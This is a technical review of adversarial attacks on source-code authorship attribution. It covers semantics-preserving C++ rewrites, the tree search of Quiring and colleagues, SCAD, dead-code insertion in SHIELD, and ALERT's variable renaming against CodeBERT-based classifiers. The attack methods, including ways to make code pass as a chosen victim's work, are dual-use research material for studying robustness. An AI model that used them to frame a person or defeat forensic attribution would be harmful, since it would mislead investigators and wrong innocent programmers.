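Suppose a transformer moves the loop's body into a new function called `add_next`. Five things can go wrong at once if it simply cuts and pastes, because `a`, `i`, `limit` and `sum` don't exist in the new function, and `return i` would leave only `add_next` when it has to leave `first_over`. The result should look like this:

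```cpp
bool add_next(int a[], int limit, int i, int& sum, int& result) {
    sum += a[i];
    if (sum > limit) {
        result = i;
        return true;
    }
    return false;
}

int first_over(int a[], int n, int limit) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        int result;
        if (add_next(a, limit, i, sum, result))
            return result;
    }
    return -1;
}
```

The `&` in `int& sum` passes the variable by reference, so `add_next` works on the caller's own `sum`. Without it, each call would get a fresh copy containing 0. For the numbers 3, 4 and 5 with a limit of 10, the original reaches a total of 12 at the third number and returns 2. The version without the `&` would compare 3, 4 and 5 with the limit one by one and return −1. The problem can be seen in the use-define chains, which link the `sum` in `sum += a[i]` both to `int sum = 0` and to the same line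 in the previous round, so its value has to carry over from one call to the next.

The body doesn't change `i`, so passing a copy of it is enough. The example published by Quiring and colleagues passes everything by reference, including the loop counter. That rule is simpler, and it is safe in a case like this.

The early `return` needs more work. `add_next` stores the position in `result` and returns whether the search has ended. If it has, the caller returns. A `break` in the body would need a similar signal, while a `continue` could become a plain return from the new function.

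This rewrite changes features that changing keywords would not. The number of functions rises from one to two and the average number of parameters from three to four. `int` now appears 12 times instead of 6, and `return` four times instead of two. The tree gains the pair "if, call" and a second function. But the nesting depth stays at two because the caller needs an `if` to pass the early return along. In Quiring and colleagues' example, the block swaps plus and minus signs in a string and never returns early, so the caller's loop contains only the call, and the nesting depth falls to one.

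### From `cout` to `printf`

C++ programmers can print with the stream `cout` or with the older C function `printf`, and many stick to one of them. Suppose `id` is an `int` and `avg` a `double`, a number with decimal places:

```cpp
cout << fixed << setprecision(3);
// many lines later
cout << "Case " << id << ": " << avg << "\n";
```

The last line becomes

```cpp
printf("Case %d: %.3f\n", id, avg);
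```

`printf` takes a format string, in which each code starting with `%` gives the type and appearance of one value. The original line contains none of this information, so the transformer gets the type of each printed item from the syntax tree and follows the control-flow graph backwards to the last `fixed` and `setprecision` commands that ran.

The C++ standard defines number output on streams in terms of `printf`, so there are exact rules for the translation. These come from its chapter *Text processing library*, and the last column shows the output for the values 7 and 1234.56:

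| Type | Stream setting | Format code | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| `int` | default | `%d` | 7 |
| `long long` | default | `%lld` | 7 |
| `double` | fixed, precision 3 | `%.3f` | 1234.560 |
| `double` | precision 3 only | `%.3g` | 1.23e+03 |
| `double` | scientific, precision 3 | `%.3e` | 1.235e+03 |

If a transformer missed `fixed`, the rewritten code would print the average as 1.23e+03. The transformer may have to search far back in the program for these settings, since the precision stays in force until the program changes it. A field width set with `setw` applies only to the next item.

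If the program sets the precision inside an `if`, the right format string depends on whether the condition held. Nobody can tell that from the source code, so the safe choice is to leave the line unchanged.

Many contest programs call `sync_with_stdio(false)` to speed up their input. After that call, `cout` and `printf` may buffer their output separately, so a program that uses both can print its lines in the wrong order. Quiring and colleagues have a transformer that switches the synchronisation on or off where possible.

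The rewrite changes the line's features by removing one `cout`, five `<<` operators and two of the three text strings, and adding a `printf`. It also changes the shape of the syntax tree. C++ groups a chain of `<<` operators from the left, so each item adds a level, and the original line's tree is five operators deep. The three arguments of the `printf` call are all on the same level.

Quiring and colleagues show how such rewrites combine in one of their impersonations. The source author's program was a solution to a contest problem about cruise control. Four rewrites were enough to make the system name the target:

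- a typedef gave `double` a second name
- the main `for` loop became a `while` loop
- the declaration of an inner loop's counter moved out of the loop
- a `printf` replaced the final `cout`

The format string of that `printf` was `"Case #%lld: %.7f\n"`. The transformer took `fixed` from the first line of the excerpt and the precision of 7 from the output line. The target's solution to the problem, which the attack never had access to, also uses `while` loops and `printf`, but prints ten decimal places.

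### Rewrites that do change behaviour

Quiring and colleagues aim to make each transformer "as semantics-preserving as possible", but they acknowledge that their string transformer does not produce strictly equivalent code. It replaces a C++ `string`, which grows to fit its contents, with an array of fixed size. In their example, `string s` becomes `char s[1000]`, which has room for 999 characters and an end marker.

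A longer word has different effects in different versions of C++. *Fixing operator>>(basic_istream&, CharT\*)* (Yuan, 2018), a proposal to the C++ standards committee, pointed out that `cin >> s` had no overflow protection when `s` was a character array, so the program could keep writing into the memory after the array. C++20 adopted a fix, and *libstdc++: Replace operator>>(istream&, char\*)* (Wakely, 2020) added it to the GCC compiler's library. The program now stops at the end of the array and leaves the rest of the word for the next read. The same rewritten file can corrupt its memory under C++17 and silently split a word in two under C++20, while the original handles the word correctly under both.

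This hardly matters in a contest entry, because the problem statement usually limits the length of the input. It matters a great deal to the developer of a censorship-circumvention tool who wants to hide their style, because a proxy reads data from strangers on the internet and a buffer overflow there is a security hole.

Widening a number type has subtler effects. On most machines an `int` holds values up to 2,147,483,647. Adding 2,000,000,000 to itself exceeds that limit, and the program will typically print −294,967,296. If a transformer has changed the type to a 64-bit `long`, the program prints 4,000,000,000, which is the correct sum. The C++ standard leaves the result of the original addition undefined, so the rewrite doesn't violate the standard even though it changes the output. On Windows, where a `long` has only 32 bits, the change would make no difference.

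Other type changes interfere with input and output. Quiring and colleagues' list of types to widen includes `char`, and C++ prints a `char` as a character but the next larger type, `short`, as a number. The letter A therefore comes out as 65 unless the transformer also adapts the output line. If a program reads an `int` with `scanf("%d", &n)` and a transformer turns `n` into a 64-bit `long`, `scanf` fills only half of the variable and the other half keeps whatever was in memory. The transformer can use the declaration-reference mapping to find every mention of `n` and change the `%d`, but only if its developer anticipated this problem.

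Some API transformers change behaviour by design. One makes a program write its answers to a file instead of the screen, and another makes it read from a file. This is harmless if the program only has to produce the right answers to a contest problem, but another program that relied on its screen output would receive nothing. Quiring and colleagues also mention corner cases where two library functions behave differently, for example when a computer runs out of memory.

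*COSET* (2019), a benchmark for machine-learning systems that analyse code, puts rewrites that only approximate the original behaviour in a separate category, which includes type changes and swaps between similar library calls. By that standard, many of the 23 declaration and API transformers are approximate. The loop conversion can fairly be called "semantics-preserving" because the language definition guarantees the equivalence.

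### Checking by running the program

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Suppose a program E could. For any program P, let A be a program that prints 1 and stops, and let B be a program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints 1. A and B are equivalent exactly when P eventually finishes, so E could determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. This doesn't rule out proving that a particular rewrite is correct.

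Quiring and colleagues ran every program on the contest's test file before and after the attack, and no program's output changed.

This check would have caught the worst mistakes above, at least where the test data triggered them. An endless loop, a lost running total or a wrong number of decimals all show up as soon as the program runs on a suitable input. It is also a reasonable test for contest programs, whose only job is to answer inputs of that kind. It can't rule out differences on inputs that the file doesn't contain. If a rewrite gives wrong results on a share $p$ of all possible inputs, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen inputs reveal nothing is

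$$(1-p)^n.$$

If an error affects one input in a hundred, 100 random tests would miss it 37% of the time. An overflow that occurs only with unusually long words is much rarer. Contest organisers choose tests to catch wrong or slow algorithms, and had no reason to look for arrays that a transformer made too small. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends treating passed tests as evidence of the tested behaviour only, since a finite set of tests can reveal a difference between two programs but can't prove they are equivalent.

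Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how often ordinary tests miss changes in a program's behavior. They asked six language models to simplify or speed up Python programs from three standard collections, then ran each original and its rewritten version on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs and compared the outputs. Of 3,538 rewritten programs, 933 behaved differently from the original, and 202 of those, about 22%, had passed all the tests that came with the collection. Having more tests didn't help, since the tests in the collection with about 21 per problem missed slightly more of the faulty programs than those in the collection with three.

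The error rate is a poor guide to how often Quiring and colleagues' transformers make errors because, unlike a language model, they follow fixed rules. But the share of errors that the tests missed matters to anyone who relies on such tests, and it is probably an underestimate, because the generated inputs must have missed some errors too.

Rule-based rewrites have been tested more directly. Quiring and colleagues published their transformers in *Source Code Imitator*, so other researchers could try them on code that didn't come from a contest. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) took 39 transformations from four published collections, including *Source Code Imitator* and Li and colleagues' RoPGen, and applied them to C and C++ functions from open-source projects. They inspected up to 20 results per transformation by hand and found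 that 23 of the 39 had changed what the code did in at least one case.

One of their examples is moving a variable's declaration into a loop, a change also on Quiring and colleagues' list. Suppose a function declares `int i;` and then uses `i` in two consecutive loops. If the declaration moves into the first loop, that `i` no longer exists in the second. The program then usually won't compile, so the mistake is easy to notice. But if the file also has a global variable called `i`, the second loop will use that one, and the mistake can stay hidden.

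The figure of 23 covers all four collections, so it isn't an error rate for Quiring and colleagues' tool. Hort and colleagues also used the transformations outside their original setting, on functions without the rest of the file. Some of these functions contained assembly code, which RoPGen's renaming rule didn't allow for. Still, a developer disguising a real project would also be using the transformers on code that their designers never tried.

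A better check, described in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026), covered 14 transformations on three large Python projects with 42,971 tests in total. The researchers applied one transformation everywhere it would fit, ran all the tests, and then started again with the next. No test changed its outcome, though they note that this isn't proof, because the tests don't cover everything the projects can do. If each transformation is safe, any chain of them is safe too. Testing them separately also makes it possible to trace a failure to its cause. Quiring and colleagues tested files only after a whole chain of rewrites, so a changed output would have shown that some transformer was faulty but not which one.

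## Searching for the rewrites that change the attribution

An attacker who has a set of safe rewrites still needs a way to find the few that change the attribution for a particular program and system. When Liu and colleagues applied rewrites at random to 100 contest programs, the systems they attacked named the wrong author only 12.64% of the time. Applying all their rewrites raised the figure to 22.46%. Their full attack, which chooses rewrites for each program, exceeded 60% in a larger experiment.

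### The gap between code and features

For images, attackers can calculate which changes to make. An image is a list of numbers, so someone who knows the classifier can compute its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the score of the answer they want. They then make each pixel slightly brighter or darker, whichever raises that score. The result is still a valid image and usually looks the same as the original.

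This doesn't carry over to source code, because the classifier's input is the feature vector $\phi(x)$, but the attacker can edit only the program $x$. Quiring and colleagues describe the difficulty of mapping between programs and feature vectors in both directions.

One edit to the code changes many features at once, as the loop conversion in the previous section did by making the file longer. TF-IDF weighting can spread the change further, because many implementations rescale each vector to length 1. Suppose a file's vector has only two nonzero entries, 3 for `int` and 4 for `cin`. Its length is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, so the rescaled entries are 0.6 and 0.8. If the attacker adds a `printf` with weight 12, the length becomes 13 and the rescaled entry for `int` falls from 0.6 to 0.23, although the number of `int`s is the same.

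An attacker may know a feature vector that would change the attribution and still have no program that produces it. The vector might contain 2.4 `while` loops, or one `else` and no `if`. It might also change the rate of `if` statements but not their number or the length of the file, which is impossible because the rate depends only on those two numbers.

Another difficulty is that a random forest gives the search no gradient to follow. Its trees vote according to thresholds, so a tree that tests whether a program has more than two `while` loops votes the same way for zero, one and two. The forest's score is therefore flat between jumps.

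Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give a general account of this problem, which also affects attacks on malware detectors. If $\delta$ is the change that the attacker wants in the feature vector and $\mathbf{T}$ is a sequence of rewrites, the result is

$$\phi(\mathbf{T}(x)) = \phi(x) + \delta + \eta$$

where $\eta$ stands for the side effects, the features that change only because the program has to remain valid. In the loop conversion, $\delta$ is one `for` fewer and one `while` more, and $\eta$ includes the extra characters. Side effects can help or hurt the attacker, and it is generally infeasible to compute them in advance.

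Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack can exist only if some permitted change to the feature vector would mislead the classifier. They also prove that an attack must exist if the attacker's rewrites can also produce every permitted change to the vector. Someone editing pixels can produce every such change, but someone editing code normally can't, and so has to search for a rewrite that works.

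The search can start from the features or from the program. Meng, Miller and Jha (2018), in *Adversarial Binaries for Authorship Identification*, started from the features. They attacked attribution of compiled programs, in which flipping a single bit can cause a crash, by calculating changes to the feature vector and then building programs to match. Against classifiers with an average accuracy of 91%, they succeeded at evasion 96% of the time and at impersonation 46% of the time. Quiring and colleagues rewrite the program first and use the attribution system's scores to decide what to do next.

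### A tree of rewritten programs

The aim of Quiring and colleagues' attack is a sequence $\mathbf{T}$ of rewrites such that

$$f(\mathbf{T}(x)) = y^*$$

For impersonation, $y^*$ is the victim, and for evasion it is anyone except the true author. $\mathbf{T}$ should be short, because a reader is less likely to notice a few changes than many.

Testing every sequence would take too long. With up to 36 transformers to choose from at each step, there are $36^5$, or about 60 million, sequences of five rewrites. At a tenth of a second each, testing them all would take 70 days for a single file.

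Hill climbing tries each rewrite once, keeps the one that helps most and repeats. Quiring and colleagues rejected it because a single rewrite may not change the score at all. An attacker who tests one rewrite at a time can't distinguish a useless rewrite from one that would help if followed by another.

They instead adapted Monte-Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. In a game tree, each node is a position and each branch is a move. In the attack, the top node is the current program, each branch is a rewrite, and each node below the top is the program produced by the rewrites on the path to it. Each node stores a visit count and a list of scores. The attack builds the tree by repeating four steps.

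**Selection** picks the node to explore next. The attack starts at the top and moves from parent to child until it reaches a node that it hasn't selected before or one without children. It has three rules for choosing among children, and it switches rules from one pass to the next:

- take the child with the highest mean score
- take the child with the fewest visits
- take the child whose scores have the largest standard deviation

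Choosing the rewrite with the highest mean favours those that have already worked, while choosing the one with the fewest visits favours those tried less often. A large standard deviation means that a rewrite's value depends heavily on the rewrites that follow it, so some of the sequences that continue from it may work well.

These rules approximate a standard formula called Upper Confidence Bound for Trees, which chooses the child $v$ of a node $u$ with the largest value of

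$$\bar{s}_v + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_u}{n_v}}$$

Here $\bar{s}_v$ is the child's mean score, $n_v$ and $n_u$ are the visit counts of the child and parent, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the child is visited more often.

In the **simulation** step, the attack generates a batch of random rewrite sequences from the selected node, each with at most five rewrites. It sends only the final program in each sequence to the attribution system and records the score. Short sequences are enough because the system can score any program, whereas a random continuation in a game normally has to reach the end to produce a result. The attack can also process a whole batch in parallel.

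**Expansion** adds the sequences to the tree. If two of them begin with the same rewrite, they share a node.

**Backpropagation** passes each score from the end of its sequence back to the top. Each node on the way adds one to its visit count and adds the score to its list.

After a fixed number of passes, the attack moves to whichever child of the top node has the highest mean score. That child becomes the new top node, and the attack starts building again from there. It stops when the system attributes the code to the target author, after a fixed number of moves, or after several rounds without improvement.

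An attacker who can query only a substitute model keeps searching after the first success, because a program that barely fools the substitute may not fool the real system. The attack collects every program that fools the substitute and submits the one with the highest score on it.

### A small search with invented numbers

Suppose an attacker wants to impersonate a victim whose score for the original program is 0.10. The first batch contains three sequences: a loop rewrite alone, the same loop rewrite followed by a change from `cout` to `printf`, and a typedef alone. With invented scores, the tree looks like this:

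```
original program    scores 0.10, 0.34, 0.16    mean 0.20
├── loop rewrite    scores 0.10, 0.34          mean 0.22
│   └── printf      score  0.34                mean 0.34
└── typedef         score  0.16                mean 0.16
```

The loop rewrite achieves nothing by itself, with a score of 0.10, but its node also receives the 0.34 from the longer sequence. The node's mean is therefore 0.22, higher than the typedef's 0.16, so the attack applies the loop rewrite first. Hill climbing would have compared only the scores of the single rewrites and chosen the typedef.

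A random forest could plausibly produce scores like these. If many of its trees vote for the victim only when a program both has a `while` loop and calls `printf`, introducing just one of the two doesn't gain those votes.

The system names the victim at 0.34 only if every other candidate has less. If the true author still has 0.40, the attack has to continue.

If the attack made another pass before moving, the rewrite it explored would depend on its selection rule. A rule that picks the highest mean would choose the loop rewrite, as would one that picks the largest standard deviation (0.12 for the loop rewrite, zero for the typedef). A rule that picks the fewest visits would choose the typedef, which has one visit to the loop rewrite's two.

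Choosing moves by their mean score can lead the attack away from the best program it has found, which in this example starts with the loop rewrite. Suppose two more random sequences start with the loop rewrite but continue with harmful changes, and both score 0.04. The mean for the loop rewrite falls to 0.13, and the attack chooses the typedef instead. It can still add the loop rewrite and `printf` later, but the typedef stays in the code. More passes make this less likely but require more queries.

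### Four attacks and the access they need

The tree search needs a system that reveals its scores and allows many queries. Other attacks assume different access or make a different kind of edit. Two of them, one by Liu and colleagues and one in *SHIELD*, target the same sort of system that Quiring and colleagues attacked. A third, ALERT, from *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022), targets language models.

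| Attack | What the system must reveal | What the attack changes | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiring and colleagues | scores | control flow, types, library calls, names | tree search |
| Liu and colleagues | author names | similar, plus some redundant code | gradient of a substitute model |
| *SHIELD* | scores | adds code that never runs | random insertions, adjusted by the scores |
| ALERT | scores | names of local variables | one variable at a time, then a genetic algorithm |

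### Using the gradient of a substitute

Liu and colleagues' attack, SCAD (source code authorship disguise), trains a substitute model to predict the same authors as the real system. The substitute is a neural network, so it has a gradient even if the real system is a random forest.

Its features are paths through the abstract syntax tree. A path starts at a token and goes up the tree until it reaches another token or the top. The `int` in `int main()` is therefore a different feature from the `int` in `int div = gcd(18, 66)`. Liu and colleagues found 103,345 such paths in their data and kept 10,000.

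The gradient estimates how a small change in each feature would affect every candidate's score on the substitute. Let $F_t$ be the victim's score and $F_j$ the score of another candidate $j$. Increasing feature $x_i$ is useful if it raises the victim's score and lowers the total of the others. The attack then assigns the feature a saliency of

$$S^+_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\left|\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

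and otherwise a saliency of zero. A mirror-image formula covers the features that are worth decreasing.

A rewrite changes several features at once, so the attack adds up the saliencies of all the features that the rewrite would increase or decrease. For example, a loop conversion might add a `while` path and remove a `for` path. Again with invented numbers, the `while` path's derivative is 0.3 for the victim and −0.2 for all the others combined. The `for` path's derivative is −0.1 for the victim and 0.4 for the others. The conversion's total is $0.3\times0.2+0.1\times0.4=0.10$. If no other rewrite has a higher total, the attack applies the conversion, recalculates and continues until the substitute attributes the program to the victim. It then tests the program on the real system and resumes if that system doesn't attribute it to the victim.

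This method looks only one step ahead, like the hill climbing that Quiring and colleagues rejected. It copes better with flat stretches because the gradient can show that a feature matters before the attributed author changes. However, a feature that moves in the wrong direction counts as zero instead of lowering the total, so a rewrite that changes many features at once can score highly even if some of the changes hurt.

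The attack uses 37 kinds of rewrite, 10 of which overlap with Quiring and colleagues' list. Several would look odd to a reader, such as writing `8` as `2*4` or returning a new variable that holds 0 instead of using `return 0`. One rewrite turns `a * b` into `a * b * c / 2`, where `c` is 2. If `a` is 50,000 and `b` is 30,000, their product of 1.5 billion fits in an `int`, but doubling it before dividing causes an overflow. All the rewritten programs passed the contest's tests, which evidently didn't trigger this overflow.

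Liu and colleagues tested the attack with 1,600 Code Jam programmers and six attribution systems, including versions of both the 2015 forest and the 2018 network. They varied the share of the substitute's candidates who were also candidates in the real system from 10% to 100%. The attack misled the systems more than 30% of the time in every setting, and more than 60% of the time when the goal was evasion. It worked better when the overlap was larger. Against the systems that used only a random forest, most attacks needed 5 to 15 rewrites and changed fewer than seven lines. The attack generally took no more than a minute per file.

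They also attacked systems that can answer "unknown" when their confidence is low. Getting such a system to attribute an outsider's file to one of the candidates was easier than getting it to answer "unknown" for a candidate's file. To get "unknown", the attacker has to make the file unlike every candidate's work.

The choice of rewrites depended on what the attribution system measured. Against the 2015 forest's features, 29.27% of the rewrites changed functions, for example by wrapping a library call in a new function. Against a network that takes words as input, 41.85% were small changes to things like names and operators. Control-flow rewrites such as the loop conversion were the least useful against both.

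For a direct comparison, Liu and colleagues ran their attack and the tree search against the 2015 forest under two kinds of access. In one the attacker saw the scores, and in the other the attacker knew the features and type of model but saw no scores:

| Candidates | Attacker has | Evasion: tree search | Evasion: Liu and colleagues | Impersonation: tree search | Impersonation: Liu and colleagues |
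|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 204 | scores | 88.79% | 90.13% | 71.25% | 70.59% |
| 1,600 | scores | 75.34% | 80.80% | 55.10% | 64.66% |
| 204 | system design | 70.75% | 69.06% | 47.96% | 50.76% |
| 1,600 | system design | 62.40% | 65.35% | 40.99% | 44.14% |

The two attacks are about equal with 204 candidates, and Liu and colleagues' attack does better with 1,600. But Liu and colleagues ran Quiring and colleagues' attack themselves and got 88.79% for evasion, well below the 99% Quiring and colleagues report, so I wouldn't read much into differences of a few points. Access to the scores had a clearer effect. Without them, each attack did 13 to 24 points worse, which is more than the difference between the attacks in any row.

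### Adding code that never runs

*SHIELD* avoids the risk of breaking a program by leaving its existing code unchanged. The attack inserts code that the program never executes, such as a function that nothing calls, or a loop that runs only while a variable is negative, placed after the program has set that variable to 10,000. It builds this code from templates for declarations, arithmetic, conditions and loops, then sends the modified file to the attribution system and uses the scores to improve the insertions.

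The test data were Code Jam programs by 200 people, with nine C++ files each. The six target systems were the 2015 forest, the 2018 network and four convolutional neural networks, a type that looks for short patterns in a sequence. There were four attacks:

| Goal | What the attacker knows about the other authors | Success across the six systems |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | nothing | above 98.5% |
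| Impersonation of a given person | nothing | 66.55% to 78.45% |
| Impersonation of a given person | two files by that person | 77.22% to 82.49% |
| Impersonation of whoever is closest in style | two files each by a group of people | 81.48% to 87.77% |

Of the three impersonation attacks, the easiest has the highest success rates. An attacker who only wants to hide their identity can imitate the programmer whose style is closest to their own, but one who wants to frame a particular colleague has to imitate that colleague, however different their styles are.

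The evasion rate also includes files that the systems got wrong before the attack, which made up between 5% and 16% of the total with 200 candidates. That hardly matters when the final rate is 99%. Two inserted lines were enough to mislead every system more than 92% of the time. The 2015 forest's first choice received 73% of the votes on average before the attack and still received 52% after it, when that choice was usually the wrong person. These results are surprising because random lines have no obvious reason to resemble one person's style that strongly.

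The paper lists impersonation rates for all 90 pairings of ten programmers on each of six systems, but the lists for three of the systems are identical. Systems that work differently would not produce the same 90 numbers, so at least two of the lists must be wrong. The error may be confined to the figure with these lists, but it makes me cautious about the differences the paper reports between systems.

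The more basic weakness is that an analyst can delete dead code before measuring style. Pierazzi and colleagues say a realistic attack must withstand this kind of cleaning. *SHIELD* runs the finished file through the obfuscator Stunnix to make the insertions harder to find. In a test with 20 programmers and systems trained on obfuscated code, evasion worked about as well as before. Impersonation became harder, with success rates as low as 51.24% without the victim's files and 54.96% with them. Readers can also see that the file is obfuscated and may suspect that someone has something to hide.

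The paper compares the insertions with Quiring and colleagues' tree search on the same 20 programmers, allowing each attack 20 queries per file. Both succeeded at evasion more than 97% of the time. The insertions did better at impersonation without samples of the victim's code, and the tree search did better with two samples, because it can copy names and type definitions from them. Twenty queries are very few for a tree search, which uses one for every random sequence it tries, so the comparison favours the insertions, which are the simpler method.

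### Renaming variables with the victim's own model

ALERT changes code only by renaming local variables. Yang and colleagues designed it to attack classifiers built on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two publicly released language models pre-trained on large amounts of code. Anyone can train these models further for a task such as attribution. The attacker can't see inside the finished classifier but can download the model it started from.

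That public model, which was trained to fill in missing words, proposes the new names. ALERT hides a variable name and collects the model's predictions for the gap. From 60 candidates for each occurrence, it keeps the 30 whose internal representations are most similar to the original name's. In one example, ALERT renames `buffer` to `queue`, while an earlier method that drew names at random chose `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Four programmers rated the names for naturalness and gave ALERT's close to 4 out of 5 and the random ones about 2.

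The attack first ranks the variables by importance. It replaces each occurrence of a variable with a marker for an unknown word and measures how much the true author's score falls. A variable's importance is the total fall over all its occurrences. Starting with the most important variable, the attack tries all the candidate names and keeps the one that lowers the true author's score most. It then moves to the next variable, and stops when the system attributes the code to someone else or no variables remain.

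If this fails, the search switches to a genetic algorithm, which starts from the best single renamings found so far. It makes new sets of renamings by joining parts of two existing sets or changing one name at random. In each round, it keeps the sets that lower the true author's score most.

Yang and colleagues tested ALERT only for evasion. On Python programs by 70 Code Jam contestants, it succeeded for 39 of 109 files (35.78%) against CodeBERT and 67 of 109 (61.47%) against GraphCodeBERT. Choosing one variable at a time produced 33 and 51 of these successes, respectively, and the genetic algorithm added the other 6 and 16. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a one-step search is a better starting point than Quiring and colleagues' argument implies, at least against neural networks, whose scores usually change a little with every edit.

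Newer attacks on code models search over larger changes. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a survey, reports that an attack called GraphCodeAttack averaged an 84.1% success rate across attribution and two other tasks. In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose several rewrites for each block of a program. Their attack, STRIKE, discards proposals that don't parse, uses the target's scores to combine the rest and then renames variables. They didn't test it on attribution. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* doesn't use a search and instead asks GPT-4 to apply a given type of rewrite.

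Language models can propose edits that nobody has programmed in advance, but their edits need more checking than a fixed transformer's. Duan and colleagues don't claim that their rewritten programs are equivalent to the originals, and they compared behaviour by running the programs for only one of their three tasks.

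## What the 2019 experiments measured

Quiring and colleagues tested their tree search on the 2015 random forest and the 2018 neural network. The search hid the true author of about 99% of files. It made the system attribute a file to a chosen victim in 69% to 81% of attempts, depending on the system and on whether the attacker had samples of the victim's code. Researchers still compare newer attacks with these results. The rates apply to short contest programs, systems trained only on unaltered code, and an attacker who could see the scores.

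### Files, authors and layout

The data are 1,632 C++ files from the 2017 Code Jam, in which 204 people each solved the same eight problems. Quiring and colleagues discarded incomplete and broken solutions, then ran every file through clang-format, a standard formatting tool, to remove differences in layout that could identify the programmer. They also expanded macros, which are abbreviations that a programmer defines and the compiler replaces with full code. Some contestants write `FOR(i, n)` instead of a loop header, for example, and an attribution system could recognise them by that alone.

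They then rebuilt both attribution systems, trained them on seven problems and tested them on the eighth, repeating this until each problem had been the test. On average, the 2015 forest identified the right author for 90.4% of files and the 2018 network for 88.4%. Both figures are within six percentage points of the original papers' results, and Quiring and colleagues say the difference comes from the missing layout features and the stricter choice of files. The code and data are public, and other teams have measured nearly the same accuracies on these files. Horlboge and colleagues got 90.1% and 87.9%, and Li and colleagues got 88.2% for the 2018 network.

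A separate test supports the decision to ignore layout. Quiring and colleagues trained a random forest on the layout features alone. It named the right author for 27.5% of the contestants' original files, but for only 4.5% after clang-format reformatted them. Guessing among 204 people would be right about 0.5% of the time, so the formatter removes most of the evidence in the layout, but not all.

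This argument is good for evasion but less complete for impersonation, because reformatting removes the attacker's habits without adding the victim's. Someone framing a colleague would also have to copy that colleague's indentation and brace style. This is easy, but the experiments didn't include it.

### Hiding the author

To test evasion, the researchers attacked only the files that each system had attributed correctly. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of these files against the 2015 forest and 99.1% against the 2018 network, failing on about a dozen files per system. The forest's accuracy fell from 90.4% to roughly 0.7%, hardly better than guessing.

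In most cases, the attack added, removed or changed fewer than five lines, in files that averaged 74 lines. For most files, this altered about half of the forest's features, mainly because TF-IDF weighting spreads a small change over many entries. The 2018 network's vectors changed less because only 12% of their entries were nonzero on average, compared with 53% for the forest, and rescaling leaves zero entries at zero.

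For a second group of files, the attack changed few of the forest's features. A small edit such as an extra `#include` line, which can leave the program's behaviour unchanged, was often enough to mislead the forest. The forest had learned which libraries each contestant tends to import. This is a real habit, but anyone can copy or break it in seconds.

The size of the edits also affects whether the system's answer counts as a mistake. If an attack rewrote most of a program, the result might keep little of the original author's style, and it would hardly be a mistake for a system that measures style to name someone else. For this reason, Li and colleagues allowed the tree search at most three rewrites per program when they ran it on the same files. A five-line edit to a 74-line program is probably small enough to avoid the problem, but the line count alone isn't enough to tell, because renaming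 one variable may change as many lines as moving a loop body into a function.

### Blaming a chosen person

Quiring and colleagues drew 20 of the 204 authors at random and had each imitate the other 19, because testing every author against every other would have meant over 41,000 ordered pairs. With eight files for each of the 380 pairs, there were 3,040 attempts for each system and each kind of attacker, those who had two sample files by the victim and those who had none.

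| System | Accuracy before the attack | Evasion | Impersonation with two files by the victim | Impersonation without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 forest | 90.4% | 99.2% | 77.3% | 71.2% |
| 2018 network | 88.4% | 99.1% | 81.3% | 69.1% |

Having the victim's files raised the success rate by 12 points against the network but only 6 against the forest. The network uses only words, so its predictions depend heavily on the victim's variable names and imports. An attacker who has the files can easily copy these, which are otherwise hard to guess. Without the files, the attack tried its stock of common choices, such as `ll` as a short name for the type `long long`, and used the scores to tell which of them helped.

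Impersonation took more editing than evasion, but usually no more than ten lines. Some files needed only a tiny change to the forest's features to evade attribution, but there was no such group for impersonation. An extra `#include` might therefore hide the author, but it wasn't enough to get the code attributed to a chosen programmer.

The averages hide large differences between victims. Nearly everyone could imitate most of the 20 authors, labelled A to T, but authors I and P were much harder to imitate against the forest. Thirteen of the other 19 authors passed for I on at least one of their eight files, and 15 passed for P.

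Quiring and colleagues write that "more than three out of four programmers can be successfully impersonated", but their 77% and 81% are shares of attempts. The share of programmers depends on what counts as success. If one success in eight files is enough, each of the 20 programmers can be impersonated by somebody. That standard fits an attacker who can choose which program to plant. An attacker with a single piece of malware to blame on a particular programmer has a much lower chance than 77%.

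In the cruise-control program from the section on rewrites, author I imitates author P. The four rewrites altered or added about ten lines of the published excerpt. The paper also includes P's own solution to the problem, which is not very similar to the forged program. P counts down with `while (T--)` and `while (n--)` and stores distances as whole numbers. The forged program counts up and uses decimal types for both distances and its inner loop counter. It also contains a typedef, while the excerpt from P's solution has none.

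The forgery therefore matched P on the features that affected the classifier's score, but someone who knew P's code could still have had doubts. This comparison is unusually demanding, since P's solution to the same problem would rarely be available in a real case.

### Which rewrites the attack used

The paper breaks down the rewrites used for impersonation by family. The second column below gives each family's share of the 36 transformers, for comparison:

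| Family | Share of the 36 transformers | Share of rewrites, 2015 forest | Share of rewrites, 2018 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template (names, includes, typedefs) | 11% | 38.42% | 48.04% |
| API (library calls) | 25% | 29.90% | 19.60% |
| Declaration (types and variables) | 39% | 14.11% | 17.88% |
| Miscellaneous (braces, `return`) | 11% | 9.15% | 4.76% |
| Control (loops, conditions, functions) | 14% | 8.43% | 9.72% |

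Template and API rewrites together make up about 68% of the total for both systems. Simko's human forgers favoured the same kinds of edit. Some of the imbalance comes from opportunity, since a program may have twenty names to change and only two or three loops.

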